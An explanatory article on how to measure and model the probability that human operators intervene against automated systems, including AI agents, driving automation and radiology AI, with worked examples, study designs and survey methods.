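# Measuring How Likely Operators Are to Override a Machine, and Using the Result in Models of Human Oversight

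## What the probability of intervention is and why oversight models need it

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person, the operator, who can stop it, correct it or set its output aside. Examples are a radiologist changing a report drafted by an AI tool and a driver taking the wheel back from automatic steering. An intervention, often called an override, is an act by which the operator stops, changes or replaces a machine decision while doing so still matters. The probability of intervention is the chance that the operator intervenes. It covers two separate chances, that the operator steps in when the machine is wrong and that the operator steps in when it is right. A good safeguard needs the first to be high and the second to be low.

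*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign and train people. It separates real-time oversight from slower kinds, such as a developer retraining a model after weeks of drift. The probability of intervention belongs to real-time oversight, where acting too late counts as a failure to intervene.

### In the loop and on the loop

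Real-time oversight has two main arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for the operator to approve each action it proposes. The machine acts by itself when there is a human on the loop, while the operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, choose the second arrangement for robots because constant input puts a heavy mental load on the operator, which limits how long the system can run and how many tasks it can cover.

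The effect of an operator's silence matters most for measurement. If the operator falls asleep, the work stops when they are in the loop, but every decision goes through when they are on the loop. An unanswered request can therefore look like an intervention in the first arrangement and like consent in the second, so anyone who counts interventions has to decide beforehand how to treat it.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not used uniformly. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by how much a person's answer can shape the result. If the operator can only let the machine proceed or halt it, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring" and group it with on-the-loop supervision, even where the machine asks first. They accept that this role can be crucial for safety, but think it especially prone to human failings. Such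 a passive role can lead to fatigue and undue trust in the machine, and the operator may lack the courage to halt a process that everyone else expects to run.

Many people now encounter this arrangement through AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask the user to approve actions along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users can develop "approval fatigue", approving one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users are still formally in the loop, but that alone does not show whether they would stop a bad action.

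### Four outcomes and three rates

A machine decision is right or wrong, and the operator intervenes or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Machine is wrong | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervenes | Catch | Needless intervention |
| Operator does not intervene | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The override rate is the share of all machine decisions in which the operator intervenes, rightly or not. The catch rate, q1, is the probability that the operator intervenes when the machine is wrong, calculated as catches divided by the sum of catches and misses. The needless-intervention rate, q0, is the probability that the operator intervenes when the machine is right. The information condition is what the operator sees before deciding, such as the raw case or the machine's output with its confidence. Both q1 and q0 hold only under a stated information condition, and a new screen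 layout can change them.

If e stands for the share of machine decisions that are wrong, the three rates fit together as follows:

override rate = e × q1 + (1 − e) × q0

An operator who intervenes on a wrong decision may replace it with another wrong one. The table still counts this as a catch, although nobody is better off. This problem mostly disappears when the operator can only block decisions.

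In an invented example, an AI agent works on a company's files and accounts, and an operator approves or blocks each action it proposes. Two percent of the proposed actions are wrong. The operator's catch rate q1 is 0.60 and the needless-intervention rate q0 is 0.05. The override rate is then 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061, or 6.1%.

Of 10,000 proposed actions, 200 are wrong, and the operator blocks 120 of these and lets 80 through. The operator also blocks 490 of the 9,800 right actions, so only 120 of the 610 blocks, about one in five, stop a wrong action. That ratio does not make the operator a poor one, because there are 49 right actions for every wrong one and even a small q0 produces many needless blocks. The operator still reduces the share of wrong actions from 2% of those proposed to about 0.85% of the 9,390 that go ahead.

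An operator who blocked 6.1% of actions at random, without reading them, would have the same override rate but would catch about 12 of the 200 wrong actions. The share of wrong actions among those that go ahead would stay at 2%, as it would with no operator. In these terms, an operator has no skill when q1 equals q0. The same override rate is also possible for an operator who catches every wrong action or one who catches none.

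| Operator (invented) | q1 | q0 | Wrong actions blocked, of 200 | Right actions blocked, of 9,800 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the example | 0.60 | 0.05 | 120 | 490 | 6.1% |
| Blocks at random | 0.061 | 0.061 | about 12 | about 598 | 6.1% |
| Catches every wrong action | 1.00 | 0.042 | 200 | 410 | 6.1% |
| Catches none | 0 | 0.062 | 0 | 610 | 6.1% |

So the override rate alone is a poor measure of oversight. When errors are rare, it depends mostly on q0. If the operator in the example caught all wrong actions instead of 60% of them, the override rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, but an increase in q0 alone from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise it by almost a full point. A manager who watched only the override rate could easily mistake an operator who blocks more correct actions for a more vigilant one. An ordinary log gives only the totals, 610 blocks and 9,390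 approvals. To split those totals, somebody has to know which actions were wrong.

### Who needs the number

Lawmakers have relied on the assumption that a person can step in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, while Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Mitchell and colleagues list intervening, reversing, overriding and disregarding outputs among the abilities that the Act expects of these people.

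These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a notice by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For AI inside products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline from October 2026. The timeline also lists most of the technical standards for high-risk systems as still in preparation.

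The Act sets no minimum catch rate, and "effectively" remains open to interpretation. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to be difficult on this point. To prove that automation bias occurred in a given oversight arrangement, an authority would need to know the correct outcome of the operator's decisions, because otherwise it could not tell a miss from a correct acceptance. For many decisions, the correct outcome will be difficult or impossible to establish.

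Safety arguments rely on the probability more explicitly. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that defend computer networks. It defines an intervention probability as the chance of a "qualified override" within a set time, given the agent's current level of autonomy and the moment. The less likely a timely override was, the more accountability the paper's formula assigns to the organisation that deployed the agent. The paper proposes estimating the probability from acknowledgement logs, the availability of the override channel and attestations that someone was on call.

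Such records are useful, but they show that a qualified person could have acted, not how often that person does act when the agent is wrong. The definition is not limited to cases where the agent is wrong. In one of the hypothetical scenarios in *SecODD*, an agent mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware, isolates a critical server and disrupts a service that customers use. The audit still marks human oversight as passed, because the test for it concerns how quickly overrides arrive.

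There is also reason to doubt operators' own impression of how well they oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. It also describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while they missed silent defects, faults that produce no visible error. Their own reports would have overstated how reliable their oversight was.

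People who build formal models often assume a value for the probability of intervention. Banik and Hovakimyan include an "override propensity" in their model of human-robot teams and leave its calibration to future work. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, vary a trust parameter that sets how often a simulated clinician overrides an AI's choice of sepsis treatment. Assuming a value is fine in a paper whose purpose is mathematical, but it becomes a problem when someone applies the conclusion to a real control room, because the conclusion still depends on the assumed value.

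### Noticing, deciding and acting in time

To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, then decide to step in, and then act before it is too late. Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight as a loop with four stages, in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring and assessing the risk together make up noticing. In their radiology example, a doctor spots a false finding in the AI's output, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report.

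Written as probabilities, the steps multiply:

q1 = P(notices, if the machine is wrong) × P(decides to intervene, if noticed) × P(acts in time, if decided)

The catch rate of 0.60 in the example can arise in more than one way. The operator might notice 80% of the wrong actions and block three quarters of those, or notice only 60% and block every one. The first operator hesitates over some of the wrong actions they notice and may need clearer authority to say no, while the second needs a better view of what the agent is about to do. In both cases the third factor is 1 because the agent waits for an answer. If the agent instead proceeded by itself after half a minute, and the first operator were fast enough only half the time, the catch rate would drop to 0.30 with no change in the operator's judgment.

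Each step can fail for different reasons. For noticing, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. The participants who oversaw the coding agent failed at this step because they ran generic checks that were not suited to revealing the defects. Deciding depends on willingness and a sense of responsibility, so the lack of courage that Chiodo and colleagues mention can make this step fail. Acting depends on permissions, skill and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. Some models cover only this last step. *Flip-Team*, a companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), uses a symbol for the chance that an override attempt succeeds, while elsewhere the same symbol stands for the chance that the human uses the authority to override.

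Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy and law to reach a similar division in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An effective overseer, they argue, has causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A person with a broken stop button lacks causal power, so their catch rate is zero even if they notice every error. A person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks self-control in the relevant sense if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues treat these as conditions that a person either meets or doesn't, but in practice an operator may meet them in the morning and not in the afternoon. The catch rate can be read as how often the operator meets all four conditions when the machine is wrong.

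One weakness of the product is that it treats noticing as all or nothing. Gaube and colleagues instead compare monitoring to detecting a faint signal, where the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. On that view, noticing comes in degrees, and deciding means setting a threshold. The same threshold applies to correct decisions that look odd, so an employer who tells operators to block at the slightest doubt will raise both q1 and q0, and has to measure both to find out whether the instruction helped.

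## Choosing the event, the cases and what operators are shown

A measured catch rate depends partly on which acts the researchers count as intervening, how soon those acts must come, which machine decisions the operators face, who the operators are and what they see. The table applies different choices to the same behaviour, that of the hypothetical operator who blocks 120 of an agent's 200 wrong actions and 490 of its 9,800 right ones.

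| What the study counts (invented) | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every block | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| Blocks, and questions put to the agent | 0.70 | 0.079 |
| Blocks within two minutes | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| Blocks of payments only | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Blocks of file actions only | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| Blocks by the first of two people who share the job | 0.75 | 0.070 |
| Blocks by the second of them | 0.45 | 0.030 |

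### Which acts count

Most real interfaces let an operator edit an action, postpone it or ask the agent for more information, as well as approve or block it. Suppose the operator in the example asks a question about each of 300 actions, 20 of which are wrong, and then approves them all. Counting the questions as interventions raises the catch rate to 140 out of 200, even though the operator approved the 20 wrong actions.

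A question followed by approval is therefore not an intervention, but is worth recording separately. The operator had some doubt about 20 of the 80 wrong actions that got past, so in those cases the operator probably noticed a possible problem but made the wrong decision.

Delays and edits are harder to classify. Delaying a backup by an hour changes nothing important, while holding a payment past its due date can have the same effect as blocking it. An edit may correct a file name or replace the recipient of a transfer. A workable rule is to ask whether the machine's decision took effect in its original form while it still mattered. The researcher should write down borderline examples before collecting data and have two people classify a sample independently.

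California recently changed a definition of this kind. Companies that test self-driving cars there used to report "disengagements". The old rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as leaving autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old duty more broadly in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). It says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. New rules replaced the requirement on 28 April 2026, the date of the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding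 to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably.

The narrower count may well suit a regulator who wants to know about system failures. It is less useful for estimating how operators behave, because it leaves out takeovers from a system that was working properly, which q0 depends on. A fall in reported takeovers after April 2026 would not show that test drivers have become less ready to step in. Neither count includes misses.

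### The deadline

An intervention that comes too late is a miss, so the definition of the event needs a deadline. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, propose a measure of lateness that compares two times. The "available operational time window" runs from the first sign of trouble to the hazardous event. The "time on procedure" starts at the same moment and ends when the danger is over, so it includes the time to notice, the time to act and the time the machine needs to respond, such as braking time. Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams*, call the difference between the two the buffer:

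buffer = available time window − time on procedure

probability of failure to complete = P(buffer < 0)

In a set of trials, the second quantity is the share of procedures completed too late. Sherry and Bashatah suggest that certifiers accept a design only if this share is below 0.1%.

Both times vary from one occasion to the next, so comparing their averages is not enough. If operators need an average of 15 seconds and have an average of 20, the average buffer is 5 seconds. If that buffer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, about 16% of interventions come too late. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* about nuclear control rooms, where analysts have usually worked with a single figure for the time a crew needs.

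In the invented example, suppose that the agent goes ahead by itself after two minutes and that 30 of the 120 blocks of wrong actions arrive after that. Then 25% of the blocks are late, and the catch rate falls to 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Jefferson and colleagues describe a model by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that adds the probability of running out of time to the probability of a cognitive error. For that sum to be correct here, both shares must be measured against all 200 wrong actions. The operator never blocks 80 of them, a share of 0.40, and blocks 30 too late, a share of 0.15, so the miss rate is 0.55. Adding 0.25 instead of 0.15 would give 0.65, which is too high, because the 25% applies only to the 120 actions that the operator tried to block.

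Waiting for enough real emergencies to time is often impractical, so Bashatah and colleagues simulate them. They divide a procedure into steps and grade each step by how visible its cue is and how often the operator performs it. They then draw a time for each step from the distribution assumed for its grade, and repeat the run many times. For a clearly visible cue whose label does not match the task, the most likely time is 0.08 seconds if the operator performs the step every day and 121 seconds if it comes up once a year or less. In one of their illustrations, 23% of runs finish too late. The result depends on the assumed distributions, and the simulation covers only operators who eventually respond.

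Operators who never respond are easily left out of the data. Sherry and Bashatah looked at 48 road accidents involving vehicles with automated functions and set aside 13 without usable data, among them cases in which the driver took no action. That is reasonable for a study of response times, but a catch rate has to include those drivers in the denominator, or it will be too high.

In three of the ten rear-end accidents with data, the driver should have braked harder. In the other seven, no intervention could have worked, because avoiding the collision would have required braking at more than 0.7 g. Such cases need their own category because they lower the catch rate, and more attentive drivers would not have raised it. Since the sample contains only accidents, seven in ten is not an estimate of how often drivers in general run out of time.

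Response times also have to come from people who do not know what is about to happen. Unlike pilots on a routine flight, test pilots know which failure is coming and what to do about it. Guidance for certifying airliners has them wait before responding to a malfunction, on the assumption that a pilot needs one second to detect it and three to react. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three seconds to a 1968 document, from a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

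### Which cases and which operators

The catch rate of 0.60 in the example is an average over easy and hard cases. Of the 200 wrong actions, 100 are payments and 100 are file actions. The operator blocks 80 of the payments and 40 of the file actions. A researcher who tested only payments would report a catch rate of 0.80.

The average catch rate can also change when the operator's behavior does not. Suppose a new version of the agent makes half as many wrong payments and just as many wrong file actions. The operator now catches 40 of 50 wrong payments and 40 of 100 wrong file actions, and the catch rate falls from 0.60 to 0.53 because the agent makes fewer of the errors that were easy to catch. A study should therefore report the catch rate for each type of case and the mix of types, so that others can calculate the average for a different mix.

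Override rates can vary widely with the cases, the operators and the date. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used records from a hospital system to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists disagreed with 16% of the AI's positive findings but only 3% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI. These rates do not measure whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Depending on the cases, radiologists and date chosen, almost any figure between 3% and 50% could be defended as the rate at which radiologists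 override the AI.

The operators in a study should come from the group that will do the job, with similar experience of the machine, and there should be enough of them. A study of ten thousand decisions by two people can estimate precisely how often those two override the machine, but it provides little evidence about other operators.

### Changing what operators see

A change to the screen does not always have the effect its designers expected. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to act as remote monitors of automated vehicles. In four 15-minute trials, each participant watched simulated journeys by three, five, seven or nine vehicles and had to hand over any stuck vehicle to a remote driver. The screen showed a timer that ran while a vehicle stood still, a text message with the reason for the stop, and a coloured border. The border turned amber ten seconds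 into a stop to show that the stop was probably temporary.

In each trial, Bogg and Birrell removed the amber alert from the last event of one vehicle. Half of these events were designed to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless stops of similar length. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both where an intervention was expected (p = .004) and where it was unnecessary (p = .002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the vehicles in trouble. They suggest that people find it hard to watch a stationary vehicle without intervening, and that the alert reassured participants that the system had registered the stop.

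The length of a stop also correlated strongly with the share of participants who intervened (r = .828). More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, in stops that lasted 45 seconds on average. Part of the correlation may arise because a stop that ends after 12 seconds leaves little time to intervene. The text messages had a large influence too. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle's message included a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it did not. A study that uses such a display therefore measures mostly whether operators follow the message.

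The timer was on the screen throughout, so its effect is unknown, although participants said they valued it. The event without an alert always came last, so tiredness or practice could have affected how participants responded. Participants had also learned to expect the amber border, so its absence may have looked like a fault. A screen that never had an alert might not make people intervene more.

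Several standard design choices deal with problems like these, and each has a price.

A factorial design combines every version of one feature with every version of another. Crossing timer on or off with alert on or off gives four information conditions. Every observation then helps to estimate both effects, and the researcher can also see whether the alert matters less when there is a timer, which would be an interaction. However, the number of conditions grows quickly, and five on-or-off features give 32. In a balanced two-by-two study with independent observations, the standard error of the interaction is also twice that of either main effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many observations.

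In a comparison between participants, each person sees only one condition. Nothing they learn from one screen can carry over to another, but differences in skill between people add noise, so the study needs many participants. In a comparison within participants, each person works under several conditions, and their results are compared with each other. This takes fewer people, but practice, fatigue or memory may distort the result.

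Random order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly over the conditions, and requires little beyond some organisation. It does not help much when one condition changes how people behave in the next, for example if an operator who has seen the AI make a bad mistake stops trusting it for the rest of the day.

A washout period is a gap between two viewings of the same case, long enough for the participant to forget it. It allows the cleanest comparison, with the same person judging the same case under different conditions, and helps prevent participants from answering from memory. However, the study takes longer, some participants may drop out, and the researcher has to check that people did forget.

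### The radiology experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used all of these methods in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, an image classifier named CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding on a list. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

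No single design could deal with both differences between radiologists and memory of earlier cases, so Agarwal and colleagues ran three.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 per condition in random order, none twice | No memory of earlier readings | No comparison of the same person on the same case |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart | Same person and same case, with and without AI | Takes months and relies on forgetting |
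| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | No AI prediction can influence the unaided reading | The AI always comes with a second look |

The washout in design 2 appears to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Random order mattered for measuring speed, because radiologists in design 2 spent about 80 seconds less on each patient in the fourth session than in the first. If the AI had always come last, it would have seemed to save a lot of time. Design 3 has this problem, and Agarwal and colleagues left that design out of their analysis of reading times.

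The experiment also gives an idea of how much precision is lost by comparing between participants. The standard error of the AI's effect on accuracy was 0.004 in the full data, but 0.018 when the analysis used only the first condition that each radiologist met in designs 1 and 2. Part of the increase comes from having 5,100 observations instead of 41,920, which would by itself make the standard error about three times larger if the observations were independent. The effect of clinical history is detectable in the full data but not in the smaller comparison.

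For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was. The slider had six labelled ranges, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". Unless they had ruled the finding out, they then chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Some could win a bonus under a binarized scoring rule, which gave them the best chance of winning if they reported their honest estimate.

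Most of the findings had no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues built a diagnostic standard. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital judged every patient, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 0.5. Accuracy in the experiment therefore means agreement with this panel. If the panel's verdict is "present" and a radiologist reports a probability of 0.7, the distance from the standard is 0.3. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality.

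| Outcome | X-ray alone | Effect of AI (standard error) | Effect of history (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 (0.003) | −0.001 (0.002) |
| Distance from the diagnostic standard | 0.226 | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Reading time in seconds | 154 | +5.9 (2.3) | +8.1 (2.5) |

Clinical history brought the radiologists about 4% closer to the standard. The AI prediction did not make them more accurate on average, even though they clearly took it into account and the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The interaction between the AI prediction and clinical history was close to zero.

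The average conceals effects in opposite directions. AI predictions helped when the AI gave a very low probability, and did harm when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were confident that a finding was absent less accurate. A rational reader who understood the AI would never do worse on average for having more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the two sources. Their model is:

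log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's prediction if the finding is present, divided by its probability if the finding is absent. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what they have already seen in the image.

The first error is giving the AI too little weight compared with one's own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 0.20, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. An ideal reader would raise the probability to 0.69, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 0.34.

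The second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI as an independent opinion although it worked from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of the finding at 0.60, while the AI puts it at 0.30. Only about 15% of the cases have the finding, so 0.30 on its own is evidence in favour, and a radiologist with the estimated weights who treats it as independent raises their estimate to about 0.64. But the AI's 0.30 already reflects the shadow, and may well be a reason to lower the estimate.

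The second error is needed to explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who only underweights the AI, with d equal to 1, is never worse off for seeing its prediction, because whenever such a reader changes a decision, an ideal reader with the same information would also choose the new decision. A model with both errors also fits the data much better than the two alternatives they tested, although they did not preregister this comparison.

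The estimated size of the first error, neglect of the AI, is less certain because it depends on how literally one takes the probabilities that radiologists reported on the slider. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrate those probabilities to match how often the findings were present, b is 0.60 and d is 0.64. The model with both errors still fits best, but the AI now gets almost the same weight as the radiologist's own reading.

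These errors affect who should read which case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the best assignment leaves nearly all cases to the AI if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, it involves radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. The assignment with the fewest costly errors does better than having a radiologist read every case, and saves $4.90 per patient.

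With ideal readers, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The result therefore depends on how these radiologists use this AI, and training might change it. The calculation also treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read their assigned cases as they read the ones in the experiment, but they might read differently once they knew that the easy cases had gone to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to other kinds of AI, such as generative models.

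### Recording belief and action separately

The slider and the follow-up decision measure different things. A radiologist who thinks a finding 40% likely may or may not act on it, depending on how they weigh a missed illness against an unnecessary test. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the radiologist recommends follow-up, apart from some random variation, when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

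where p is the probability the radiologist has in mind. From the two sets of answers they could estimate the cost ratio on the right. Its median was 0.49, so the typical radiologist treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm and acted once p passed roughly one third. The spread was wide. A quarter of the estimates were below 0.27, which puts the threshold at 21% or lower, and a quarter were above 1.26, which puts it at 56% or higher. Two competent radiologists who both report 40% can therefore make opposite decisions without disagreeing about the X-ray.

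The summary figures also suggest that the radiologists in designs 2 and 3 used different thresholds. The average reported probability was almost identical, at 0.25 in design 2 and 0.24 in design 3, but the radiologists recommended follow-up in 40% of cases in design 2 and only 23% in design 3. The spread of the probabilities also differed somewhat between the groups, but it would be hard to explain a gap this large by that difference alone.

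The same holds for the operator of the invented agent. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a payment is wrong. If a miss seems nine times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 10% and the operator blocks the payment. If a colleague complains about every block, so that the two errors seem equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the operator lets the payment through. If the researcher recorded only actions, the second case would appear as a miss, and a manager might order more training in spotting fraud even though the operator had already suspected it. If the researcher recorded only probabilities, they would have to guess the threshold, and the estimated catch rate would depend on that guess.

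When the machine gives a probability instead of a decision, the researcher also needs a threshold above which the output counts as a positive decision. If CheXpert gives a probability of 0.40, a radiologist who recommends follow-up has overridden it if the threshold is 0.5, but agreed with it if the threshold is one third. The researcher has to set the threshold before counting any overrides, and should preferably use the one the machine would have in service.

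Asking for both answers has drawbacks. As the radiologists were told, one doctor does not usually both read the image and decide on treatment, so the estimated thresholds come from a role that many participants do not have at work. Stating a probability may also make people think harder. To check this, researchers can leave out the slider for a random subset of cases and see whether operators still intervene as often.

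## Asking operators what they would do

A survey of operators is the cheapest way to estimate how often they intervene. It can also cover screens that don't exist yet and accidents that researchers don't want to stage. The result is a stated probability, which is the respondents' estimate of how often they or other operators would intervene. It can differ greatly from the actual rate.

### Five ways to ask

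The operator who approves or blocks an AI agent's payments and file actions could answer a question in any of five formats. One uses an eleven-step scale that Juster (1966) tested in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* for predicting what households would buy.

| Format | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Direct percentage | The agent proposes to pay a regular supplier, whose account number changed yesterday. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that you would block the payment? |
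| Frequency | Think of 100 payments to a wrong account. How many would the operators on your team block before the money leaves? |
| Juster scale | Taking everything into account, what are the prospects that you would block this payment? Choose a step from 0 (no chance or almost none, 1 in 100) to 10 (certain or practically certain, 99 in 100). |
| Written scenario | It is ten to five and 30 requests are waiting. The agent wants to pay 9,000 euros to a new supplier and gives its confidence as 95%. How likely are you to block the payment? (Other versions change the hour, the amount or the confidence.) |
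| Paired comparison | Which would the operators on your team be more likely to let through, a payment to a wrong account or the deletion of a folder that someone still needs? |

The percentage question describes what the operator would see and does not mention that the account is wrong. If it did, almost everyone would say they would block the payment, because they would no longer have to notice the error. The frequency question can mention the error because the respondent has to estimate how many such errors go unnoticed, and the answer gives a catch rate directly. For needless interventions, it is better to ask about 1,000 correct actions than 100, so that people can report low rates in whole numbers.

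Juster wanted to replace questions about whether a household planned to buy something, because many households without a plan still had some chance of buying. In a pilot survey of 192 households in a Detroit suburb, more than 80% of those in the highest probability class bought a car within six months, compared with fewer than 10% in the lowest. But the scale is too coarse for rare events, because it has no step between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. For household appliances, the average answer seemed too high if Juster counted a 0 as 2.5% and too low if he counted it as zero. If every operator in the invented example answered 0 about the 9,800 right actions, the survey would predict 245 needless blocks with a 0 counted as 2.5%, and none with it counted as zero.

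Written scenarios help researchers find out which features of a case matter. If the hour, the amount and the confidence each have two versions, there are eight scenarios, and one person can answer all of them in a few minutes. The researcher then compares the average answers, as in any factorial design. But people give a survey scenario their full attention, while at work the same payment may be the two-hundredth of the day, so scenarios probably make noticing look easier than it is.

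### Fifty-fifty and round numbers

People often answer 50% when they have no idea how likely something is. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that many of them are using "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I don't know", without a number in mind.

The wording of the scale can make this worse. In the Detroit survey, Juster described every step in words alone, except the middle one, which also had "50-50" next to it. Answers clustered there, and interviewers sometimes suggested that step to people who hesitated. In a second survey of some 800 households, he gave every step numerical odds, such as 6 in 10 for a "good possibility", and the peak in the middle disappeared. The new labels may not fully explain the change, because he also added practice questions and a longer introduction, and the households came from a different population.

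A few operators who answer 50% because they don't know can badly distort the estimate of a small probability. If 18 of 20 operators put their needless-intervention rate at 5% and the other two say 50% for this reason, the average is 9.5%, which raises the predicted number of needless blocks from 490 to 931. Using the median helps, since it is still 5%. It also helps to offer "don't know" as an answer, or to ask everyone who says 50% whether they meant an even chance.

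Most people also round their answers. Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed using each person's answers to many questions to estimate how coarsely they round, then treating each answer as a range. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 is probably rounding much more than someone who says 3, 47 and 72, so the first person's 50 should count as a wider range than the second person's 47. This method requires several questions per person, which is a good reason not to rely on a single question in a survey.

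### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Better wording of the question does not help when people are wrong about themselves. David Dunning and his colleagues asked students how they and other students would behave, then observed what students did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews the results. The first two rows of the table come from experiments he published with Nicholas Epley in 2000, and the last two from later work with Emily Balcetis.

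| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

Students were far too optimistic about themselves and somewhat too optimistic about others. A conscientious person would also like to think they would stop a dangerous action, so operators will probably overestimate their own catch rate in the same way.

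The jigsaw experiment is the most useful one for comparing information conditions. Being in a group reduced helping by 27 percentage points. Students expected a drop of 22 points in others and practically none in themselves, so a researcher relying on their self-predictions would have concluded that the situation made no difference. Their predictions about others were more than 20 points too high in both situations, but the difference they predicted was close to the real one. Dunning's explanation is that people see others as subject to circumstances and themselves as acting on their intentions. Operators may well accept that a long queue makes their colleagues careless without expecting it to affect their own work.

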